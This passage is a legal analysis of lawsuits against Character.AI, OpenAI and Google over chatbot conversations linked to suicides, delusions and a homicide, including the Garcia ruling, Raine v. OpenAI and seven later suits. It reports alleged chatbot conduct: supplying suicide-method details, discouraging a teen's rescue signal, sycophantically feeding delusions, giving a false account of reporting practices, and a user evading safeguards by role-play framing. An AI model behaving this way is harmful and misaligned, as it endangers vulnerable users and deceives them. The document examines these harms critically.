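The plaintiffs answer the Section 230 defence by arguing that the company itself created the harmful words, and the First Amendment defence by arguing that nobody was expressing anything through those words. These arguments are in tension, but they can both be true, because a manufacturer is responsible for what its machine does even if the manufacturer meant nothing by it. But a judge who thinks the chatbot speaks for the company, rather than being its machine, will probably reject the second argument.

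### The ruling of May 2025

All the defendants filed motions to dismiss, the federal equivalent of a demurrer, with Judge Anne Conway in Orlando. She signed her ruling on 20 May 2025 and let most of the case continue.

The defendants argued that Character.AI's users had a First Amendment right to receive its replies. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law against selling to young men. But the defendants still had to show that the replies were speech. They compared the chatbot's characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, and to people on social media. Conway replied that they had to explain how a chatbot resembled those things, and that they had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (large language model) were speech.

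Conway drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in Moody v. NetChoice, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett had asked what happens when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide which ones are hateful. She wasn't sure that a human being had then made an expressive choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like this than like ordinary editing. She was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage, but she didn't rule that it wasn't, and the defendants could have raised the question again once both sides had gathered evidence.

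The product liability claims posed a problem because Florida law does not define a product. The legal restatement that the state's supreme court follows gives examples such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Judges elsewhere had refused to extend strict liability to the ideas in video games or Dungeons & Dragons books. But in 2022 a Florida judge had treated the app of Lyft, the ride-hailing company, as a product, because the plaintiff claimed that the app itself had distracted a driver. Conway similarly held that Character.AI was a product as far as Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, but not as far as they concerned ideas or expressions within it.

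Age checks are clearly part of the app. The human mannerisms are harder to classify, because a character can stutter or claim to be real only through its words. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. That reasoning fits the missing age checks, which let a 14-year-old in. But applied generally, it would make almost any harmful reply grounds for a design claim, since every reply depends on how the company built its model.

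She dealt with the remaining claims more briefly.

| Claim | Result | Conway's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | continues | By releasing the app, the defendants created a foreseeable risk that they could control |
| Negligence per se, under a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for under-16s | continues | Neither side had properly argued whether the conversations fell under the law |
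| Failure to warn | continues | Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers |
| Deceptive trade practices | continues | Characters claimed to be real people, and Sewell allegedly believed it |
| Unjust enrichment | continues | The defendants allegedly gained subscription fees and Sewell's data |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | dismissed | The conduct involved no physical contact, and was directed at Sewell and not at his mother |

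Google remained a defendant. Garcia had alleged that Google first built the model behind Character.AI, that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised computing, and that Google's researchers had studied the dangers of such models. Conway found these allegations enough to support two theories: that Google had supplied a defective component, and that it had knowingly helped another company distribute a defective product. To win on the second theory, Garcia would have had to prove that Google actually knew of the defect.

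The founders objected that a Florida court had no authority over them personally. Conway gave Garcia's lawyers time to gather evidence on that point and allowed the founders to renew their objection after 90 days. *Litigation Case Study*, from the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that supported the suit, therefore overstates the ruling when it says she "pierced the corporate veil". That would have meant treating the founders and their company as one, and she had not decided whether to do so.

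### The free speech objection

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by FIRE, a group that campaigns for free expression, accuses Conway of "only a cursory analysis" of the First Amendment. FIRE points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. Character.AI cited a 1980s suit in which parents blamed their son's suicide on the Ozzy Osbourne song "Suicide Solution". It isn't obvious why a family should be able to sue over what a chatbot says as a fictional queen if it can't sue a singer over a song about suicide.

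Conway's reasoning is also open to a more basic objection. She accepted that the right in question belonged to the listeners, but then looked for a human choice behind the words. Readers can learn from a text or be moved by it whoever or whatever produced it. If chatbot output had no constitutional protection, a state could forbid chatbots to answer questions about abortion or to criticise its governor, and human readers would lose access to those answers and that criticism.

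The Tech Justice Law Project (TJLP) responded to critics in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement from the day after Conway signed the ruling. TJLP identified the core issue as whether the model is a defective product that foreseeably harms young people. That doesn't really meet the objection, because the critics argue that much of the supposed defect consists of speech.

A better reply is that Osbourne sang the same words to everybody and couldn't know who was listening, while Character.AI allegedly composed new replies for one child, in private, after he had confided suicidal thoughts. An adult who did that might well be liable. Having used only words would not rule out liability, since people can already sue over fraud and defamation. Later plaintiffs would probably be safer arguing that the Constitution permits liability for this kind of speech than relying on a judge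 to say that it isn't speech.

FIRE also notes that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a suit. A company with a good constitutional defence may therefore have to pay for discovery, or settle, before an appeals court considers that defence.

### What the ruling means in California

Conway is a federal trial judge in Orlando, and her decisions do not bind other judges, even in her own district. She also interpreted Florida law when she decided what counts as a product, and California's courts decide that question under California law. Those courts must follow the US Supreme Court on the First Amendment, but it has not ruled on chatbot output, and they are free to disagree with Conway.

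A California judge can still find her opinion persuasive. The same is true of Kuhl's 2023 decision to dismiss the strict liability claims against social media companies, which supports the opposite conclusion.

Conway's distinction between an app and its ideas also helps Garcia more than it helps most of the people suing OpenAI. Only two of the eight cases in the November 2025 petition concern minors. Adults can't easily complain that a company failed to check their age, so they have to rely more on features such as flattery and a human-like manner, which are closer to the expression that Conway did not treat as a product.

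The ruling made chatbot suits look more promising. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman predicted that it would lead more lawyers to file them, but he warned that such early victories might offer "false hope". The Character.AI cases ended before a trial or an appeal, so they did not show whether he was right.

### The settlements

By November 2025, SMVLC and TJLP had six suits pending against Character.AI in federal courts, for Garcia and five other families. In one Texas suit, the plaintiffs alleged that the app had encouraged two children to engage in harmful activities. The firms also represented several families who had not yet sued.

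Character.AI had meanwhile introduced a separate model for users under 18, with limits on sensitive content, and begun notifying teenagers who had spent more than an hour on the app. In October 2025 it raised its minimum age from 13 to 18. Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* notes that this followed TJLP's suit, but also mentions investigations by state attorneys general, so it's hard to say how much the suits achieved on their own.

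On 7 January 2026, court filings showed that Garcia had reached an agreement with Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The deal included four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) reported that the filings described a "mediated settlement in principle" covering suits in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. The settlement still needed final terms and court approval. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the documents did not disclose the terms. By July, Character.AI was describing a comprehensive settlement of all claims in the families' lawsuits over alleged injuries to minors.

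The settlement gave later plaintiffs less than a court victory would have. No jury decided whether a chatbot had caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's rulings on speech or products. As with the social media settlements, the terms are confidential. American courts also generally exclude settlements offered as proof of liability, so lawyers for other families can't use this one for that purpose.

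By settling, the companies also avoided the risk that an appeals court would turn Conway's ruling into a binding precedent, and the plaintiffs avoided the risk that it would be overturned. Other plaintiffs can still cite the ruling. For TJLP, which Jain set up to hold technology companies accountable through the courts, a favourable appeal decision might have been worth more than any payment. But the choice belonged to the families, because American lawyers must accept a client's decision to settle.

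The two organisations had also hired several experts on AI and related subjects, and expected them to be useful against OpenAI. They say in the petition that the first suit against OpenAI, which TJLP helped prepare in the summer of 2025, drew heavily on the Character.AI case.

*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reported in October that Character.AI was bankrupt, after struggling with revenue and facing several suits over the deaths of minors. A bankruptcy filing ordinarily halts lawsuits against a company and leaves people with unpaid injury claims competing with its other creditors. New plaintiffs therefore have more reason than Garcia did to pursue Google, but they would have to prove the connection that Conway found only plausible.

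## Raine v. OpenAI and the Edelson firm

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, searched his devices afterwards and found months of conversations with ChatGPT about ending his life. On 26 August 2025 they filed the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI, in San Francisco, also naming its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant.

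The Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers when they launched the case, describes it as the first over harm from a general-purpose chatbot. Unlike Character.AI's role-playing characters, ChatGPT helps with homework, code and letters, so OpenAI can point to far more benefits when a jury weighs a design's risks against its benefits. The parents can reply that the company could have kept all those benefits and still changed how ChatGPT handled suicide.

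### Two sets of lawyers, then one

TJLP investigated the case in the summer of 2025 and began preparing the suit. It then joined Edelson PC, a plaintiffs' firm with offices in Chicago and San Francisco, and the *Complaint* (2025) lists lawyers from both organisations. By the autumn TJLP had left, and only Edelson lawyers appear on the October amended complaint. In the November petition that the San Francisco Superior Court later granted, TJLP described itself as "no longer counsel", though it had worked on every part of the original complaint. It gave no reason for leaving, and Edelson PC's own accounts of the case don't mention TJLP. On 6 November TJLP sued OpenAI again, this time with SMVLC.

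### The design and the launch

The Raines brought claims for strict liability and negligence, each covering both the design and the lack of warnings. They also sued for unfair competition, wrongful death and survival. They want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users. Unlike four of the later plaintiffs, they did not plead negligence per se.

According to the parents, Adam began confiding in ChatGPT in late 2024, and from January 2025 it gave him detailed information about suicide methods. In March he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans so that somebody would find it and stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to. In his last conversation with ChatGPT, a few hours before his mother found him, it allegedly assessed his preparations and offered to improve them.

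OpenAI can argue that Adam could have found information about methods elsewhere, but that argument doesn't work for the March exchange, in which he described a way to be rescued and ChatGPT's reply discouraged it.

The parents blame much the same features as the later petition does, including ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI had turned on by default and Adam left on. The memory allegedly recorded that he was 16, which would make it hard for OpenAI to claim it couldn't have known he was a child.

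The parents cite ChatGPT's handling of copyright as evidence that a safer design was feasible. ChatGPT refuses requests for the full text of *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, and the parents argue that OpenAI could have made it refuse to discuss suicide and end the conversation in the same way. Their examples show that the model could refuse requests, but not that it could end conversations. When Adam asked for a picture of a public figure, it declined and then offered to help with something else. That kind of refusal might still have been enough if it had applied to questions about suicide methods.

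The parents also allege that OpenAI rushed the release of GPT-4o. They say Altman moved the launch up to 13 May 2024 after learning that Google would present its new Gemini model the next day, which cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week. Altman allegedly overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. An employee later recalled that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, resigned the day after the launch, and Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team, resigned within days.

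Most of this comes from press reports and former employees' public statements, and it is better evidence that OpenAI rushed the launch than that the rush caused Adam's death. The staff who complained about the squeezed schedule evaluate catastrophic risks, which Leike's team also worked on. It isn't obvious that either group would have tested how the model treats a depressed teenager after months of conversation, however long OpenAI had delayed the launch. The company also had eleven months between the launch and Adam's death to find the problem, and what it learned in that time may matter more than the hurried week.

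The parents have better evidence in the system card, or safety report, that OpenAI published with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. They cite scores from it showing that GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time when testers asked a single question, but only 73.5% of the time in conversations of several turns. The parents infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions before releasing it. OpenAI's internal records should show whether they are right.

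### The chat logs and the moderation scores

The Raines' lawyers reviewed Adam's conversations with ChatGPT and report that he mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. By March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on the service.

They combined this with scores from OpenAI's moderation software, which estimates how likely a message is to contain material such as self-harm or violence. The software allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm, rising from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. It gave 181 of those messages a probability above 50%, and 23 a probability above 90%.

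The lawyers present these figures as a record of what OpenAI's systems detected at the time, but they don't explain how they obtained them. A family doesn't normally have a company's internal data when it files suit. The complaint refers to the Moderation API, a tool OpenAI offers to outside developers, so the lawyers may have run the logs through it themselves. If the figures come from OpenAI's own records, the company had repeated warnings about this boy and did nothing. If the lawyers produced them after his death, the figures show only that OpenAI could have detected the danger.

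Adam's last photograph, which showed his preparations, scored 0% for self-harm. That score supports the claim that the safety system was defective, but weakens the claim that OpenAI knew what was happening. Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* noted that such software detects statistical patterns and does not understand a crisis as a person would.

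### What the amended complaint added

In the *First Amended Complaint*, Edelson PC made a more serious allegation, that OpenAI had deliberately removed a rule that would have protected Adam. The evidence comes from OpenAI's guidelines for its models' behaviour, known since May 2024 as the Model Spec.

| Version | Instructions on self-harm, as the family's lawyers quote them |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, with a reply such as "I can't answer that" |
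| 8 May 2024 | Help users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and do not "change or quit the conversation" |
| 12 February 2025 | Self-harm is no longer on the list of disallowed content. Try to prevent imminent harm, do not encourage or enable self-harm, and never quit the conversation |

The second version appeared five days before GPT-4o, and the third two months before Adam died. According to the lawyers, his use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April, and messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. The timing is consistent with their theory, but also with his illness getting worse for other reasons.

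The lawyers describe the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the words they quote cover only requests for content that promotes or depicts self-harm. It isn't clear that those words applied to somebody who simply said he felt suicidal. In the same complaint, the lawyers also allege that the 2024 Model Spec still required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests. Both allegations can be true if OpenAI allowed the model to talk about suicidal feelings but not to supply instructions. In that case, some of the replies Adam received broke OpenAI's rules, and the jury would have to consider why.

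On the day the parents sued, OpenAI offered a partial explanation in a post called *Helping people when they need it most*. It wrote that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" over a long conversation. The family's lawyers treat this as an admission that OpenAI knew of a defect in ordinary use. They also call it a distraction from the change in the rules, and state that Adam often received no warning even in a first exchange. Plaintiffs may argue alternative theories like these, but the lawyers will probably want to lead with one at trial.

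There is also a reasonable case for keeping a suicidal person talking. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that a member of OpenAI's safety team told the New York Times the company had trained ChatGPT not to cut off such conversations because users find it jarring. The model was supposed to continue while directing them to helplines. According to the amended complaint, a group of clinicians recommended a middle course in September 2025, in which ChatGPT would immediately say that it is not human and cannot give the necessary support, and direct the user to a trusted person or a crisis line. A jury could find that OpenAI was right to drop blanket refusals but negligent in what it replaced them with.

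Whether the change was deliberate also affects how much the plaintiffs could win. As in Kaley's case, they must show malice, oppression or fraud to obtain punitive damages, and a company that knowingly removed a protection is in a worse position than one that tested too little.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it, arguing that his full chat history showed this. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company relied partly on Adam's statements to the chatbot that he had experienced significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he first used it.

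According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, OpenAI also stated that Adam was taking a medication that could make suicidal thoughts worse. In its filing, OpenAI added that he had sought information about suicide from another AI service and a website, and that by his own account he had asked people he trusted for help and they had ignored him. The family's lawyers acknowledge the earlier history in the amended complaint, where they quote Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11.

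OpenAI also says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Neither side's count is very informative without the conversations. ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions of suicide presumably include many of the messages that urged him to get help, and some of those messages may also have given him the information he was asking for.

OpenAI's remaining defences are contractual. Its usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and its terms forbid users from bypassing its protective measures. It also cites a clause limiting its liability, as NBC News reported in *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, and a warning on its website about relying on the chatbot's answers. In the filing, quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*, the company blames "unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of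 ChatGPT".

Such claims about a son are painful for a family to read, but a defendant accused of causing a death has to be able to raise other causes, and Adam's history is OpenAI's most serious point. Courts have also traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone liable for a suicide because they regard it as the dead person's own act. But the Raines need to prove only that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in his death, and a vulnerable person can be harmed by something that would not have harmed anybody else. If OpenAI had good reason to know that Adam was suicidal, his history may even strengthen the argument that it should have taken more care.

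OpenAI's defence based on its terms of use looks weaker. California lets minors cancel most contracts, and if a minor dies, the heirs can cancel them. Misuse is a good defence to a product liability claim only when the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI had prohibited the use of ChatGPT for suicide and had instructed the model on what to do when users raised the subject, so it had clearly foreseen this kind of misuse.

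OpenAI's argument that Adam evaded its safeguards is stronger. He got past some warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as creating a character. OpenAI could foresee that too, but jurors may be less willing to blame a company when someone deliberately bypassed its safeguards.

Jay Edelson, the firm's founder, called OpenAI's filing "disturbing". In a statement quoted by Carrier Management (2025), he accused the company of blaming everyone else, and even Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The amended complaint had already responded more fully on the directions to seek help, arguing that they did little good while another instruction told the model never to quit the conversation.

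OpenAI complains in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the parents published selected parts of the chats that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them. By 17 December the family had decided to keep only some of them sealed, which suggests that its lawyers are not afraid of the public seeing more of the context.

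OpenAI's lawyers had also asked the family for footage of Adam's memorial services and a list of attendees. Edelson called such requests "despicable". OpenAI says it seeks only information relevant to the case, and people who knew Adam could testify about his state of mind. Other families deciding whether to sue can now expect similar requests.

### Safety changes after the filing

In its 26 August post, OpenAI said it planned to add parental controls and a way for teenagers to name an emergency contact. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that OpenAI also wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. The company was consulting more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries and wanted to build a network of licensed professionals people could reach through ChatGPT. Ars Technica was wary of the network because it would make ChatGPT a mental health platform just after its safeguards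 had allegedly failed.

OpenAI introduced the parental controls in September 2025. Parents can limit how their teenagers use ChatGPT, and OpenAI says it alerts them if its system detects that a child may be in distress. The Raines' lawyers call the controls superficial because parents have to find them and turn them on, and because OpenAI did not verify users' ages. They also allege that the controls do not alert parents when a child discusses suicide, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description.

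On 14 October Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could safely relax its restrictions in most cases. He promised a version of ChatGPT with more of what people had liked about GPT-4o, and erotica for verified adults from December. The family's lawyers cited the post in their amended complaint as evidence that the company still prioritized keeping users engaged.

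OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced that adults would soon be able to choose a trusted contact for the company to notify if they seemed to need support. OpenAI had also developed tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. These tests address the weakness the Raines had identified in the GPT-5 system card.

The suit may have hastened some of these changes, but it is hard to say which. OpenAI published its first list on the day the parents filed, so it must have already been working on at least part of it. Journalists, clinicians and the US Senate, where the Raines testified in September, were also putting pressure on the company. The changes could still matter at trial. California courts generally exclude later safety improvements as proof of negligence but have allowed them as evidence in strict liability cases.

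### Edelson PC

Edelson PC built its reputation on privacy litigation, where firms often bring class actions on behalf of everyone whose data a company took in the same way. Each person's loss is usually small, and many people don't know about it, so the lawyers have to find out what the software did. The firm employs its own technologists and investigators to do this. It represented the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups against Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, and obtained an agreement that bars Clearview from offering its products to private customers nationwide. It was also part of the team that secured a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from Anthropic.

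The firm says that its in-house laboratory tests and reverse-engineers chatbots' safety systems. It credits its "technical investigations" with discovering that OpenAI had dropped the refusal rule before releasing GPT-4o. In the amended complaint, though, the evidence for that change is OpenAI's own written guidelines. Noticing the difference between the versions took careful reading more than engineering. The moderation scores look more like laboratory work, which is another reason their source matters.

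A death case also has different economics from a class action. The damages for one client can be large, but lawyers have to investigate the medical history, family and state of mind of the person who died. In a May guide to its lawsuits, Edelson PC (2026) says it takes cases "on a full contingency basis".

Edelson PC says it represents dozens of families in cases over suicide, murder, mass violence and personal injury, and more families in AI harm cases than any other firm in the world. It offers no client list to support the comparison. It also says these are "not cookie-cutter cases", and its clients' claims do vary. The clients include a father who blames Google's Gemini for his son's death, a woman whose former partner allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her, and families suing over a school shooting in British Columbia.

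But much of the Raine complaint would fit any heavy user of GPT-4o. The pages on memory, flattery and the hurried launch contain little that is specific to Adam, and the November petition describes ChatGPT's features in almost the same words. TJLP worked on both documents. The individual investigation that Edelson PC emphasises will be more valuable on causation, where clients' histories do differ.

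### The killing of Suzanne Adams

In December 2025 Edelson PC brought what it describes as the first wrongful death case to link a chatbot to a homicide. The firm's client is First County Bank, the executor of the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old from Greenwich, Connecticut. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself at their home on 5 August 2025. The bank sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft in San Francisco, and later joined the Raines in opposing coordination with the other ChatGPT cases.

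The bank alleges that over months of conversations ChatGPT confirmed Soelberg's paranoid delusions, told him he had "divine cognition" and helped him build a conspiracy theory with his mother at its centre. He had posted many of his exchanges with chatbots online. OpenAI can point to earlier troubles here too, since police reports from late 2018 onwards describe alcohol abuse and suicide attempts. The Raines could read Adam's conversations on his own devices, but the bank represents the mother's estate and not the son's, so it may have to rely on discovery for conversations he didn't publish.

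Adams was not the one using ChatGPT, which in some ways strengthens her estate's position. She had not accepted OpenAI's terms for her son's account or evaded any safeguard, so the company can't blame her for misuse. California has also let bystanders sue the makers of defective products since 1969. The state's supreme court reasoned that bystanders may deserve more protection than buyers, who can at least inspect a product and choose a reputable maker.

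The harder problem is that another person committed a crime between the alleged defect and the death. Courts often treat a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation unless the defendant could have foreseen it. The bank therefore has to connect ChatGPT first to Soelberg's delusions and then to his violence against his mother. Most people with delusions never kill anyone, so proving that ChatGPT worsened his delusions would not be enough.

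For the negligence claims, the estate must also show that OpenAI owed Adams a duty of care. People generally have no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's violence. California made an exception in 1976, in Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California, for psychotherapists whose patients pose a serious danger to an identifiable victim. OpenAI can reply that it is not a therapist and had no such relationship with Soelberg. The estate's better argument is probably that it needs no exception, because it accuses OpenAI of making Soelberg more dangerous, not merely of failing to stop him.

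A failure-to-warn claim is also difficult to make. The Raines argue that a warning would have led them to supervise or prevent Adam's use of ChatGPT. A notice on Soelberg's screen would not have reached his mother, and he might well have ignored it because he believed that she was plotting against him. The estate would have to show that a warning could have changed his behaviour, or that OpenAI should have warned the public more widely.

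Even if the bank wins, the jury may assign much of the blame to Soelberg, as the killer. In California a defendant generally pays only its own share of non-economic damages, such as compensation for the loss of a relative's companionship. If the jury found OpenAI 20% responsible, the company could therefore owe only a fifth of those damages, and Soelberg's estate would owe the rest.

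## The seven suits of 6 November 2025

For ten weeks, the Raines' suit was the only one of its kind against OpenAI. On 6 November 2025, SMVLC and TJLP filed seven more in California state courts, one of them with the Lanier firm. Four of the suits concerned people who had died by suicide. The plaintiffs in the other three said that ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions.

The lawyers wanted to show a pattern. *Shamblin v. OpenAI* (2026), *Irwin v. OpenAI* (2025) and *Brooks v. OpenAI* (2025) all open with the sentence "This tragedy was not a glitch or an unforeseen edge case." A jury might blame one death on one troubled user, but would find that harder with seven people of different ages who had similar conversations with the same model. Still, the lawyers chose which cases to file, and ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so we can infer little from the resemblance about how often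 such harm occurs.

### The people and their claims

All seven suits name OpenAI and Altman as defendants and make the same five claims: strict liability for the design and for the lack of warnings, negligence on the same two grounds, and unfair competition. The families of the dead add further claims.

| Person and age | Home | County of the court | Alleged injury | Additional claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
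| Zane Shamblin, 23 | Texas | Los Angeles | Isolation, depression, death by suicide | Wrongful death; negligence per se (encouraging suicide and manslaughter) |
| Amaurie Lacey, 17 | Georgia | San Francisco | Dependency, death by suicide | Wrongful death; negligence per se (encouraging suicide) |
| Joshua Enneking, 26 | Florida | San Francisco | Dependency, death by suicide | Wrongful death; negligence per se (encouraging suicide) |
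| Joe Ceccanti, 48 | Oregon | Los Angeles | Delusions, time in hospital, death by suicide | Wrongful death; negligence per se (encouraging suicide) |
| Jacob Irwin, 30 | Wisconsin | San Francisco | Delusions and mania, 63 days in hospital | None |
| Hannah Madden, 32 | North Carolina | Los Angeles | Delusions, loss of her job, debt | None |
| Allan Brooks, 48 | Ontario, Canada | Los Angeles | Delusions, damage to his finances and reputation | None |

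The ages come from the firms' announcement, published by the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025). The petition to coordinate the cases is attached to the San Francisco Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The petition gives Enneking's age as 26 in one place and as 32, Madden's age, in another. It also lists wrongful death among Madden's claims, although Madden is alive.

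The complaints contain similar slips. Irwin's lawyers call him "she" in one paragraph and a minor in another, and Brooks's lawyers refer to a "fatal injury" in California, although Brooks is alive and lives in Canada. These mistakes don't affect the merits, and the lawyers can correct them. But the mistakes show how much text the firms reused, and they could help OpenAI argue that the lawyers began with a theory and fitted the clients to it.

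The cases differ more than the text their complaints share suggests. Lacey asked ChatGPT about a method of suicide and gave a harmless explanation when it hesitated. OpenAI can compare this with Adam Raine's evasions, but Lacey's next messages allegedly made his purpose clear, and ChatGPT still raised no alarm.

Enneking asked what it would take for OpenAI's reviewers to report a conversation. ChatGPT replied that reviewers seldom alerted the authorities, and usually only over imminent plans with specific details. According to Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, he then gave such details for hours, but nobody came to help him. Later that month, OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. The free speech defence looks weak here because his mother can point to a false statement about the company's own service that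 her son allegedly relied on.

Kate Fox sued over the death of her husband, Ceccanti, who had been using ChatGPT to plan a nature sanctuary. It began answering as a being called "SEL" and praised his theories about time. Madden had asked ChatGPT about spirituality, and it allegedly told her she was a "cosmic traveler", encouraged her to leave her job and dismissed her worries about debt. Strict liability mainly compensates physical injury, and plaintiffs usually have to recover purely financial losses some other way, so Madden's lawyers need to prove a psychiatric injury as well as the debts.

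### From feeds to conversations

The lawyers built the design claims around the five features they later listed in the petition. Each feature serves some of the same purpose in these claims as feeds, notifications and like counts did in the social media cases.

| Feature of ChatGPT | Nearest social media feature | Example from the complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent memory | Personalised recommendations | ChatGPT stored details of Irwin's breakup and his supposed discoveries, and drew on them later |
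| Human-like manner | None; other users supplied the human contact | It told Shamblin in 2023 that it was "just a computer program", and by late 2024 greeted him like an old friend |
| Sycophancy | Like counts | It reassured Brooks whenever he asked whether his ideas were real |
| Prompts to continue | Autoplay and notifications | It explained pi to Brooks, then offered him a diagram |
| Constant availability | Endless feeds without a default time limit | It answered all 1,460 messages that Irwin sent in 48 hours |

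In suing over chatbots, the lawyers can again make some arguments they lost in the social media cases. Judge Gonzalez Rogers blocked claims over endless feeds and missing time limits, but her reasoning is hard to apply to ChatGPT, which generates its own replies.

Of the five features, memory probably best supports a design claim, because OpenAI could switch it off by default or let a family clear it after a crisis. Irwin's lawyers allege that when he returned to ChatGPT in July, after about two months away, it drew on its saved memories, greeted him as "you glorious maniac" and resumed the old subject. A chatbot without memory could not have done that. The lawyers weaken their argument by defining the feature with a quotation about models reproducing their training data, which is different.

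The complaint about availability is the weakest. Encyclopaedias and crisis lines are also available all night, and many people would call that a benefit. A better complaint is that nothing interrupted a man who was sending a message every two minutes. One possible remedy is a default time limit, like the two hours a day for teenagers in the Meta settlement, though courts may be slower to limit adults' use.

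The financial motive is also less obvious than it was with social media. Meta sells advertising, so an extra hour on Instagram earns it money. Irwin paid OpenAI a flat monthly fee, so his 1,460 messages used computing power without bringing in more revenue. His lawyers say OpenAI wanted engagement to win market share. Brooks has a more direct example. Within a week of his first questions about his theory, ChatGPT told him that a paid subscription would let them work "almost like lab partners", and he bought one. But the model may have produced that pitch without being trained to sell upgrades, and his lawyers would have to find out whether OpenAI trained it to do so.

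### Adults, survivors and the suicide statute

The law journal article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes the plaintiffs' approach as an attempt to apply "familiar tort doctrines" to a novel situation. Six of the seven people in these suits were adults, unlike Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine.

Contracts bind adults more firmly than minors. OpenAI's terms require arbitration, which would take a dispute away from a jury, and cap the company's liability at $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater. Irwin's lawyers argue that the terms are unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce, and that the sign-up page hides them in faint print above a large black button. But they describe the page as it looked in October 2025, and Irwin began using ChatGPT in 2023, so they will need to show what he saw. Shamblin's parents have a simpler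 argument, at least for their own losses, because they never agreed to the terms.

Three of the plaintiffs, Irwin, Madden and Brooks, can tell a jury what they believed at the time and why, and their doctors can describe their treatment. Their cases also don't require a court to decide whether a suicide was the person's own act. But OpenAI's experts can examine them, and its lawyers can question them under oath about any other strains in their lives.

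None of the seven lived in California. Suing there helps keep the cases in state court, because a company sued in its home state generally can't move a case to federal court merely because the plaintiff comes from elsewhere. Shamblin died in Texas and Enneking in Florida, so OpenAI may argue that those states' laws should decide whether it is liable. The families can reply that OpenAI designed the product in San Francisco.

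This matters most for negligence per se, which the Raines had not pleaded. In California, breaking the statute creates only a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done.

All four families rely on the ban on encouraging suicide, which covers only deliberate encouragement. Shamblin's parents also cite section 192(b) of the Penal Code, on involuntary manslaughter. This crime requires a serious enough lack of caution but no intent to kill, so they could try to prove it with evidence about the hurried safety tests. Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* describes the parents as the first plaintiffs to accuse OpenAI and Altman of manslaughter.

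Lanier Law Firm's *OpenAI Suicide Lawsuit* lists manslaughter first among the counts in the parents' civil suit. The parents are using the crime as a standard of care. If they win, OpenAI will owe damages, but the suit cannot send anyone to prison because only a prosecutor can bring a criminal case.

### Jacob Irwin's case, from design to injury

Irwin worked in cybersecurity and used ChatGPT mainly to write code. He is autistic and had no history of psychiatric incidents, according to his lawyers. His five-year relationship ended shortly before Christmas 2024, but until March 2025 he still sent ChatGPT only 10 to 20 messages a day, nearly all about work. In April he started discussing physics. ChatGPT praised his ideas, and by 18 May he was telling his mother that he had discovered a way to travel faster than light.

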